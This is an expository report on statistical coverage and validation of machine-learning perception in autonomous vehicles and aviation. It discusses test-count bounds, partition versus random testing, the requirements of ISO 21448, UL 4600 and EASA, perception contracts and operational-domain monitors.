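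They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which seems less safe. Suppose an aircraft is 30 feet below the intruder and descending at 240 feet per minute, with 10 seconds to go. It is moving away, but will be only 70 feet below when the two pass. A wrong advisory could also turn a diverging aircraft back towards the intruder. So the study's claim that it preserves all safety-relevant combinations doesn't seem to be true.

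The last reduction cut the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The low score isn't surprising, since they hadn't designed those simulations for coverage. The same data had covered 6,455 of the 192,000, so the reduction removed more than two-thirds of the covered combinations.

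The percentage also depends on the bins. Doubling the bin width for all three remaining variables would leave roughly 9,550 combinations, and the same data could cover anywhere from 2.6% to 21% of them. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrariness as one reason that coverage criteria lack credibility. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations is probably more useful than the percentage, because a developer can turn it into new tests.

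### Why one test per bin isn't enough

Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once one data point falls in it, whatever the outcome. They call this "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, show how far apart coverage and success can be. They simulated emergency steering at a T-junction 1,880 times, varying speed, time to collision and road friction, and report 100% coverage of the parameter space. The steering avoided a collision 81% of the time. (Some of the other collisions may have been unavoidable.)

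Even if VerticalCAS passed every test, a single pass in a bin would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95% for that bin. If it failed in 95% of the bin's encounters, it would still have a 5% chance of passing one randomly chosen test.

To see what a real bound would take, suppose a developer wants the failure probability to be at most 0.1% in every bin. A bin above this limit passes n independent tests with probability at most 0.999ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1000). There are 76,416 bins, so the probability that at least one bad bin passes is at most 76,416 times as large. For 95% joint confidence this must be no more than 5%:

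76,416 · e^(−n/1000) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 1,000 · ln(76,416/0.05) ≈ 14,240.

That's 14,240 failure-free tests per bin, or 1.09 billion in all. Covering the original 55,296,000 combinations to the same standard would take about 1.15 trillion tests. The number per bin rises only to about 20,800, so nearly all the increase comes from having more bins.

This calculation lets the developer judge each bin separately, keeping those that pass and excluding those that fail. A developer who will make no claim unless every bin passes needs only about 2,995 tests per bin, or 229 million in total, because if even one bin is above the limit, the chance that the whole set passes is at most 5%. That many tests per bin is too few for a developer who excludes only the failing bins, because if all the bins were slightly above the limit, about 3,800 of them would pass by luck.

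Only a simulator could run that many tests, and using one requires evidence that its results match those on the road. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate 83% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, short of the 95% they wanted. An error limit of 0.1% would require a much closer match.

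Knowing how often conditions occur allows far fewer tests. If the system passes one randomly chosen test in each of the 76,416 bins, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound gives 95% confidence that the bins' failure probabilities add up to at most ln(20), or about 3. If no bin makes up more than 0.1% of real encounters, the overall failure probability is therefore at most 0.3%. The developer needs only a cap on each bin's share, not the complete mix of encounters. Sampling encounters at their real frequencies would take about 3,000 failure-free tests to establish a limit of 0.1%, but that limit would hold only for that mix.

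Covering every bin without knowing how often each one occurs doesn't give a useful ambiguity radius either. With one test in each bin, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be as large as ln(76,416), or 11.2 nats, and 3.5 nats was already too large for the four-condition detector.

### Between the test points

Tests cannot cover every point in a continuous range, so developers interpolate between tested points, assuming that the error rate changes gradually. Suppose the detector's miss rate changes by at most 0.4 percentage points for each mm/h of rain, and the developer tests at 1, 3 and 5 mm/h. Every rainfall rate from 0 to 5 mm/h is then within 1 mm/h of a tested one, so the miss rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the one measured at the nearest tested rainfall rate.

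Using the tests on both sides can give a tighter bound. If the miss rate is 1.0% at 1 mm/h and 1.2% at 3 mm/h, it can't exceed 1.5% anywhere between them. It reaches 1.5% only if it rises at the maximum rate of 0.4 points per mm/h from the first test point and then falls at the same rate to the second.

The slope of 0.4 is an assumption, and those two tests don't confirm it. The miss rate rose by 0.2 points over 2 mm/h, an average slope of 0.1, but it could have risen steeply and fallen again in between. The haze proofs showed a jump of this kind for the picture of a truck, and detection also changed erratically in rendered rain.

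Sampling error makes even the average slope hard to measure. With 1,000 pedestrians at each rain rate and a miss rate of about 1%, the 95% margin on the slope is about ±0.44 points per mm/h, which is larger than the slope. Measuring at closer rain rates widens the margin, because the same sampling error is divided by a smaller gap between rates.

Interpolation also requires many more test combinations as attributes are added. If an ODD has ten attributes and each can add 0.4 points between test points, the total can reach 4 points. Three values per attribute make 59,049 combinations. Reducing the total to 0.4 points requires a grid ten times finer for each attribute, with 25 values per attribute, or about 95 trillion combinations.

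Statistical models can make choosing test points more efficient. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes GUARD, a method that uses Gaussian processes instead of fixed bins. A Gaussian process predicts the result at an untested point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly results can vary, which is another form of the slope assumption. Proofs like those for haze avoid this assumption, but Stefani and colleagues note that they are often hard to apply to large networks.

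### Partition testing and random testing

Dividing the ODD into bins and testing each one is what software engineers call partition testing. Random testing instead draws cases from a probability distribution, here the operational profile, so common conditions get most of the tests. Zhao and colleagues treat driving a vehicle for many miles as random testing, because scenarios occur at their natural frequency.

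A major objection to coverage is that it doesn't estimate the remaining risk. Even after 100% coverage, the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario is unknown, because it depends on each logical scenario's failure probability and share of operation, and coverage doesn't measure either. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also weights each crash by its consequences, so a rare scenario can contribute a lot to the risk if its crashes are severe.

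Zhao and colleagues also doubt that partition testing always finds the faults that matter. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

The comparison assumes a vehicle with a single fault, which the developer repairs completely if a test reveals it. In this example, there are 100 logical scenarios and a budget of 1,000 tests, and the fault affects a tenth of one scenario. Partition testing runs ten tests in each scenario, while random testing draws tests from the operational profile. The last two columns show the expected failure rate after testing and any repair.

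| Faulty scenario's share of operation | Failure rate before testing | After random testing | After partition testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.0035% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.037% | 0.035% |
| 20% | 2% | Almost 0 | 0.70% |

Partition testing does better than random testing when the faulty scenario makes up a smaller share of operation than of the tests (1% here), and worse when it makes up a larger share. Its gain in the first row is less than 0.006 percentage points, much smaller than its 0.70-point loss in the last row, although these figures ignore how severe the failures are.

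Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is some evidence that testing should cover ordinary conditions as well as rare cases, but it doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them.

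Stefani and colleagues, by contrast, want every bin covered regardless of its likelihood. They argue that testing across all combinations exposes gaps that testing one parameter at a time would miss. They concede that weighting all bins equally can direct effort to improbable ones, and would let a developer filter these out if the certification authority agreed.

The strength of their position depends on how well the frequency of each condition is known. Random testing under the detector's test mix would give rainy nights 3% of the tests, which is too few for a winter in which they make up 15% of operation. If the claim has to hold for every permitted mix, then under Bishop and Povyakalo's bound each condition needs the same number of tests.

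Developers can combine the two approaches by testing rare conditions heavily and weighting the results by how often those conditions occur. Zhao and colleagues accept that partition testing can estimate the remaining risk if the developer uses the frequencies both within and across logical scenarios. Liu and colleagues propose predefined tests alongside a simulation of natural traffic. The simulation uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common and then corrects the crash rate to account for this.

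Suppose a developer tests the four-condition detector on 1,000 pedestrians in each condition. The developer can weight the same results by either the test mix or the winter mix. The table compares this plan with one that divides the 4,000 pedestrians according to the test mix.

| Plan for 4,000 pedestrians | Standard error for the test mix | Standard error for the winter mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
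| 1,000 in each condition | 0.17 points | 0.19 points |
| Divided according to the test mix | 0.15 points | 0.38 points |

Testing equal numbers of pedestrians in each condition makes the estimate slightly less precise if the mix of conditions stays the same, but twice as precise if winter changes the mix. Weighting the results by condition works only if the pedestrians tested in each condition resemble those the detector will meet, and it can't correct for scenarios missing from the catalogue.

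## What do ISO 21448, UL 4600 and aviation guidance require?

ISO 21448 and UL 4600, two safety standards for automated driving, both call for a developer to argue that testing has covered the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. So does the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator. But none appears to set a numerical level of coverage or a limit on distribution shift. Whether a developer must state how often conditions occur depends largely on the argument the developer chooses.

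### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm while working as designed, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car's perception isn't accurate enough, even though nothing in the car is broken. ISO calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a triggering condition. The standard's goal, the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), is the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses.

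The first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision. DIN, the German standards institute, gives October 2025 as the start of that work on its project page, *Road vehicles*.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The numbers for the two hazardous areas come from the headings of ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The examples here are for the shuttle.

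| Area | Kind of scenario | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A dry street by day |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Rain at night, once tests have shown a high miss rate |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Grease on the camera housing, if nobody has thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar road sign that the detector handles correctly |

The developer's task is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. For a known hazard, the developer can improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by removing rainy nights from the ODD. The developer has to find unknown hazards before addressing them in either way.

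The ODD doesn't determine these areas, since a condition the ODD permits can belong to any of them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard explicitly doesn't limit the search for hazards to the ODD. A driver switching the system on outside its ODD counts as a potential triggering condition.

ISO also uses a broad definition of the ODD that includes conditions of the system itself, such as its sensing capabilities. The shuttle's developer could therefore list a clean camera housing as a condition, but only if the developer had thought of it.

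### From accident statistics to a test distance

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk considered reasonable, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as completing an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour.

An annex to the standard works through an example with an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes without cause. Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps:

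1. Choose a benchmark. Here, unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.
2. Turn the benchmark into a rate. If a country's vehicles drive 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions (invented figures), the accepted rate A is one event per 3 million km.
3. Calculate how far the vehicle must drive without a single unintended braking. If such events follow a Poisson distribution, the distance is τ = −ln(α)/A, where α caps the probability that an unacceptable system passes by luck.

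With α = 5%, the distance is about 9 million km. A test that allows one event requires 14.2 million km. The developer has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because extending a failed test would give an unacceptable system another chance to pass.

If only one in ten unintended brakings leads to a collision, the accepted rate of unintended braking is ten times higher, and the distance falls to about 900,000 km. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that such fractions depend on the system. For example, a vehicle whose ODD permits only traffic jams is more likely to have a truck in front of it, so a fraction measured on other vehicles may not apply.

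The formula also assumes that the rate per kilometre does not depend on the mix of conditions. Suppose 10% of the 9 million test kilometres were in rain, but 30% of the kilometres in deployment are. If the system brakes without cause only in rain, the failure-free test is consistent with a rate of up to one event per million km in deployment, three times the accepted rate. This factor of three is the multiplier S in Bishop and Povyakalo's bound.

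ISO 21448 addresses this problem qualitatively, by requiring "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The tests must show that the system meets the criterion in the scenarios it can reasonably be expected to encounter during its lifetime. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the developer must also justify the choice of routes for road tests.

Another method in the annexes explicitly accounts for how often the vehicle encounters objects. The rate of collisions with objects the vehicle fails to detect is the rate of encounters times the probability of failure per encounter. Suppose the accepted rate is again one collision per 3 million km, and records show with 97.5% confidence that there is at most one encounter per 1,000 km. The vehicle may then fail in at most 1 of 3,000 encounters. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 11,100 encounters without a failure, and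 the overall confidence is at least 95%.

On the road, that many encounters would take about 11 million km, more than the original test. The method saves effort only if many encounters can be staged on a test track or simulated. But it makes the effect of a shift easy to calculate. In a town where encounters are three times as common, the limit would be 1 failure in 9,000 encounters, and the test would need about 33,200 encounters.

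None of these calculations is compulsory. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's binding "shall" statements are limited to short, abstract lists of objectives. The clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy allow a developer to assess every risk qualitatively. The standard uses the term "occurrence" for the probability of encountering a triggering condition in operation, but does not formally define it.

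Putze and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses a numerical limit on harm needs numerical evidence. They propose bounding the probability of harm by summing the contributions of all known triggering conditions. Each term in the sum includes the probability of its triggering condition, so a developer using this method would have to estimate how often each condition occurs.

Setting a separate validation target for each class of scenario has a similar effect. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide an overall acceptance criterion into these targets. To combine the risks from each class into an overall risk, developers need to know how common each class is.

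### Residual risk from unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, even though developers can't write tests for scenarios nobody has thought of. It recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. A long drive includes unknown scenarios at their natural frequency, so driving 9 million km without a failure puts an upper bound on the combined rate of failures from known and unknown scenarios.

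The drive can still miss unknown scenarios. One that occurs once per 100 million km has only a 9% chance of appearing in 9 million km. The limit also holds only for the mix of driving in the test, and reweighting the results can't correct for a condition that nobody recorded.

The 2022 edition therefore added a clause requiring a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release. The process can include checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Monitoring could reveal a harmful shift, but it doesn't limit one beforehand.

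Betschinske and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how much testing is necessary. They assessed ten ways of reducing the test distance, including simulation and Bayesian statistics, and found that none could fully replace road tests.

### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third and most recent edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

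UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In slides on the standard, Koopman (2021), an engineer who helped write it, gives the example of a claim that a system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the vehicle detects them and steers around them, and the evidence consists of tests, analysis and simulations. Each part of the argument can become a claim with its own evidence.

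UL 4600 includes long lists of "prompt elements" to keep developers from overlooking something. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these range from mandatory points to recommendations and pitfalls. Many concern unusual aspects of the ODD, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

The lists are deliberately incomplete, and developers should add whatever matters in their own ODD. The scope text on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, gives the example of a vehicle that is the first to enter a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales but no lane markings. If the ODD includes such a field, the standard covers this situation.

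UL 4600 doesn't define how much evidence is enough. UL Standards & Engagement states that it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. Mühlenstädt and Bause, however, write that both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 define coverage criteria and how to measure coverage. The two descriptions are compatible if the standards call for developers to define and measure coverage but don't prescribe a level.

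The draft that went to a vote was a little more specific about perception. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), it required developers to report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. But such a rate is ambiguous unless the mix of conditions is specified. For the four-condition detector, a developer could report either 0.92%, from the test mix, or 1.83%, from the winter mix.

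### Performance indicators

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which connect the safety case to what happens in operation. Each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on the result. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim loses some of its support and the developer has to find out why the crossing occurred.

Suppose the safety case for the four-condition detector claims that it will miss at most 2.38% of pedestrians in winter. That bound assumes that the actual winter mix is within a radius of 0.10 of the estimated mix, which limits the share of rainy nights to 25%. An indicator could therefore use 25% as its threshold. A share of 30% would show that the assumption has failed, even if the vehicle hasn't hit anyone.

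Other conditions could shift while rainy nights stay below 25%. A stricter performance indicator would measure the total variation distance between the actual mix of conditions and the winter estimate, with the ambiguity radius of 0.10 as its threshold.

Koopman distinguishes between leading and lagging metrics. The condition mix is a leading metric because it can change before an accident happens. Accident counts are a lagging metric, and the delay can be long. If a braking system brakes without cause once per million km, three times the accepted rate in the earlier example, a fleet that drives 100,000 km a month will take ten months on average to record the first event. Pedestrians missed by the detector are also hard to count, since the misses go unrecorded unless another sensor or a human reviewer finds them.

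Koopman describes field feedback as a way "to handle surprises". An indicator can show that the deployment has left the assumed range, but only after the vehicle has operated outside it.

### EASA's objectives on completeness and representativeness

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets numbered objectives for applicants, including DM-08 on the data and LM-16 on the trained model. Stefani and colleagues explain that these and other objectives together call for representative data and complete verification across the ODD. The anticipated way to comply with DM-08 is to use test data that covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues add that the process for demonstrating this level has not yet been determined.

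A test set can be complete without being representative, or representative without being complete. A test set with equal numbers of pedestrians in each of the four conditions is complete, but the detector's average miss rate on it is 2.4%, which differs from its rates under both the test mix and the winter mix. A sample of 100 images drawn at random from real operation is representative on average, but has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a condition that occurs 1% of the time.

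Data also has to be representative of some distribution, and an ODD doesn't specify one. For the take-off component, data from coastal airports wouldn't be representative of take-offs by an airline in the Andes. So to meet the objective, an applicant seems to need an estimate of how often conditions occur, for one deployment or a range of them.

Stefani and colleagues interpret completeness as exhaustive coverage, so they wanted a test in every bin for VerticalCAS. The ForMuLA report, by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, instead proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. Its case study applied this check only to combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and assessed the distribution visually, without a numerical score. The report does not specify how large the subspaces should be.

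Aviation has numerical targets for system failures. Putze and colleagues cite guidance that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The ODD objectives contain no comparable figure for coverage, at least as Stefani and colleagues describe them.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness in aviation.

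### Related standards and type approval

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), known as ISO 34502, is a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It includes a clause on deriving test scenarios by "covering the relevant scenario space", a phrase almost identical to one in ISO 21448. One annex addresses whether traffic data are sufficient to set parameter ranges, and another describes random testing to find unknown critical scenarios. ISO labels both annexes "informative", so they give guidance, not requirements.

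*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists two newer documents: ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025), which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggested about as much real-world test driving for level 3 systems as for state-of-the-art level 2 systems. This bases the amount of testing on existing practice rather than on an acceptable risk.

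Regulators can give these standards legal weight. UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires the people who audit them to be competent in ISO 21448. Under the German rules on autonomous driving that Putze and colleagues described in 2023, compliance with ISO 21448 is enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A developer could therefore satisfy that part of the German rules without a numerical coverage level or an ambiguity radius.

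The table summarizes the answers for the three main documents.

| Document | Condition frequencies | Numerical coverage level | Bound on distribution shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 (2022, under revision) | Only if the chosen argument uses them | None; coverage must be "sufficient" | None; monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Apparently left to the safety case | None; the developer argues that the evidence is enough | Apparently none; mandatory indicators after release |
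| EASA concept paper (2024), DM-08 and LM-16 | Implied by representativeness, with no set method | The whole ODD, to an undefined "necessary level" | Apparently none |

### Should the method stay open?

The main argument for leaving the method open is that systems and their ODDs differ too much for a single method. *Mobility Engineering*'s "Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard" reports Koopman's view that developers need to address only the points that matter for their vehicle, and that UL 4600's long lists are meant to keep them from missing any. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said nobody can design a vehicle from the standard, but it forces a developer to structure the safety argument.

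A fixed number could also do harm. If a standard required 95% coverage, a developer could reach it by using wider bins or broader categories. A mandatory ambiguity radius would have similar problems, because even a radius derived from a physical law, like the one for fog, can be too large to give a useful guarantee.

Critics object that "sufficient coverage" then means whatever a developer can persuade an assessor to accept. Under UL 4600, a system is safe if its risk is acceptable as defined in its own safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that this gives latitude to the people who write the safety case. Putze and colleagues find that ISO 21448 has few requirements compared with UL 4600 and the aerospace standards. They also find that it never defines "hazardous behaviour", a term that several of its central definitions depend on.

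For example, one developer might test the four-condition detector only on rainy days and dry nights. These tests cover every value of weather and light, and the developer might report a miss rate of at most 2%. Another developer might test all four conditions and report 6%. Both could claim sufficient coverage, and the first would appear to have the safer detector.

The criticism seems stronger when applied to reporting than to the choice of method. A standard could let developers choose their own method and still require them to publish the mix of conditions in their tests and the largest shift at which their claim would hold. An assessor would then see that the first developer had no data from rainy nights.

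## Can the domain be fitted to tested performance and monitored in operation?

A developer can fit an ODD to test results by working out how much perception error the control system can tolerate, then keeping only the conditions in which the error stays within that limit. In a simulated landing system, this produced a domain in which every test landing was safe. However, the safety proof holds only if the perception error stays within an assumed bound, which the perception system sometimes exceeds. The vehicle also has to detect when it leaves the domain, and the developer needs separate evidence that the monitor doing this works.

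### From tolerated error to permitted conditions

Suppose the shuttle has half a metre to spare on each side of its lane. At each step, its controller removes half of the sideways offset that the camera reports. If the true offset is x and the camera's error is e, the next offset is

x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e.

If the shuttle's current offset x and the camera error e are both at most 0.5 m in either direction, the next offset is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 m, so the shuttle stays in its lane. The control loop therefore tolerates a camera error of up to 0.5 m. If tests found errors of up to 0.2 m in dry weather, 0.4 m in rain of 3 mm/h and 0.7 m in rain of 5 mm/h, the developer would lower the rain limit in the ODD from 5 to 3 mm/h.

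The 0.5 m bound is a simple perception contract. In general, a contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system is allowed to produce. The contract must meet two requirements, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the actual estimate falls in M(x) in every permitted condition. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates in M(x) the controller receives. Loosening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. If no contract achieves both, the developer can remove permitted conditions until one does.

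### DAREPC and the landing aircraft

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called DAREPC that automates this search. Its main example is an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The perception code is real, but the aircraft and its surroundings are simulated. To land safely, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

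Two settings describe the conditions: the brightness of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The algorithm also needs a nominal condition in which landing is known to work, here a brightness of 1.0 and an angle of 0. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample aircraft states and light settings at random, run the perception code on the resulting images, and compare the estimates with the true states.
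2. Fit the centre of M(x) by ordinary regression and its radius by quantile regression, which finds a radius that a chosen share of the errors stay within.
3. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if all its estimates stayed within the contract.
4. If these states always lie inside the boxes, stop and return the contract and the remaining light settings. If at some moment they all lie outside, return a counterexample.
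5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, remove light settings in which the estimates are far from the truth, and repeat.

The radius depends on the state, so the contract can allow different errors far from the runway and close to it. For a target of 90% conformance, Li and colleagues fit the radius to 91% of the sampled errors, leaving the extra percentage point as a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples for a margin of ε with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000.

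The algorithm found a safe set of light settings after 12 rounds. In a second example, a racing drone flies through gates in varying fog and light. The table compares the two examples.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the fitted samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
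| Safe flights in the conditions kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the conditions removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

In a separate test with a target of 85%, they started from a fixed pool of 80,000 samples and removed light settings along with their samples. Conformance was 85.9% with no refinement, 87.5% after three rounds and 89.1% after six, when 62,638 samples remained. The contract also became tighter each time, so the higher conformance didn't come from allowing larger errors.

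The search also found a hazard that limits on brightness alone would not exclude. With brightness between 0.95 and 1.1, close to the nominal value, perception worked badly when the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees). Glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but with a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception was reliable, because the sun made up for the dim ambient light. An ODD therefore needs to limit brightness and sun angle in relation to each other. It would also need units, since the simulator's brightness scale isn't in lux.

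### What a 90% contract proves

The safety proof shows that the aircraft stays inside the boxes if every estimate during a landing stays within the contract. A contract that holds for 85% or 90% of samples doesn't meet that condition. Each simulated landing involved about 1,000 estimates. If each one independently had a 98.6% chance of conforming, all 1,000 would conform in about one landing in a million.

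Yet all 30 landings were safe, and 29 stayed within the region the algorithm had computed. An estimate outside the contract often does no harm. If the shuttle is in the middle of its lane, a camera error of 0.9 m moves it only 0.45 m. If it is already at the edge of its half-metre margin, the same error in the wrong direction would take it to 0.7 m from the middle. The proof doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the direct evidence of safety is the 30 landings. On their own, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

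A developer can turn conformance into a safety figure, without assuming independence, by adding up the probabilities of a violation across a landing. A failure probability of at most 0.1% per landing then requires each of the 1,000 estimates to violate the contract with probability at most one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent samples without a violation, as many images as in 3,000 landings. But 3,000 complete landings without a failure would support the same 0.1% directly. The contract therefore seems more valuable for finding bad conditions, and for reusing perception tests with a different controller, than for reducing the amount of testing.

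The conformance rate also depends on the distribution of the samples. For the same landing contract and light settings, it was 92.4% on the random samples and 98.6% on states visited during simulated landings. It could as easily be lower, for example if an airline lands more often in light settings where perception is weak.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. A domain fitted to average performance therefore still needs an ambiguity radius. With a total variation radius of 0.1, guaranteed conformance falls from 90% to 80%. When only the mix of conditions changes, a developer could avoid this drop by requiring the system to meet the target in every small group of light settings, as with the worst-condition risk.

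### Correcting the estimate at runtime

A condition can stay in the domain if the system acts more cautiously in it. The true state is unknown during a drive, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract in reverse to find the set of states that could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. If the camera reports a car 30 m ahead, and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35 m, the controller behaves as if the car were 22 m away.

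Since computing this set directly is difficult, they trained a neural network to predict it from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They tested a simulated car that follows its lane behind another vehicle, on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks.

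The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe, and those 33 took on average 2.8% longer to complete than with perfect perception. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when it didn't, which violated the proof's assumption.

With a simple geometric steering rule, the correction made all 15 unsafe combinations safe, but with the two other controllers it made 12 and 6 safe. All three controllers used the same perception networks in the same weather. A domain fitted to tested performance is therefore specific to the whole control loop, and a developer who changes the steering software would have to fit it again.

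### Drawing the domain around recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, fit a domain to the conditions in which a system has operated, without measuring how well it performed. They place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded condition. The height αᵢ(x) of bump i is 1 at its own record and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets the score

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)),

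with the product running over all records. If two records contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ.

The algorithm bases the width of the bumps on the typical gap between neighbouring records and gives isolated records narrower bumps. The developer can also supply conditions known to lie outside the domain. If one of these scores above a set limit, the algorithm repeatedly narrows the bump that contributes most to the score until the score falls below the limit.

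The developer sets aside some records, decides what share of valid conditions the domain may wrongly exclude, and then chooses the threshold ζ by conformal prediction. With 999 records set aside and a limit of 10%, ζ is the 100th lowest score. As before, the limit is guaranteed only if future records are exchangeable with those set aside. In tests on artificial domains with a 10% limit, the method excluded between 9.85% and 10.35% of valid conditions.

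They also applied it to the vertical collision-avoidance system and its horizontal counterpart, whose intended domains are known. With the same 10% limit, over 99% of the validation points that the fitted domains accepted were inside the known ones. But the fitted domains accepted only 59% of the validation points inside the known vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records don't cover large parts of the known domains. This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies to future records that resemble past ones.

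Another test left out records from a dangerous region, in which two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of each other. A convex hull around the remaining records wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from this region, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. Marking the region's other records as outside the domain reduced the kernel method's rate to 0.55%.

A condition can be common in the records and still be unsafe. Christensen and colleagues state that their domain shows where data are dense, not where the system works. A developer could combine the two approaches by marking as outside the domain every condition in which the component exceeded its tolerated error. The algorithm would then exclude those exact conditions, but it might not exclude untested ones nearby.

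### Learned monitors

All these domains are sets of conditions that a vehicle may be unable to measure directly during operation. A learned ODD monitor instead uses a sequence of the vehicle's observations to predict whether the vehicle is about to leave the conditions in which the system is safe.

A monitor's training data can come from a simulator. A developer varies the weather, light and starting position, records sequences of observations, and labels each by whether the system violated its safety requirement soon afterwards. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to learn monitors from simulations of TaxiNet, a neural network that helps an aircraft follow a taxiway by camera. The developer can then run more simulations to look for cases where the monitor is wrong, and use them to train the next version.

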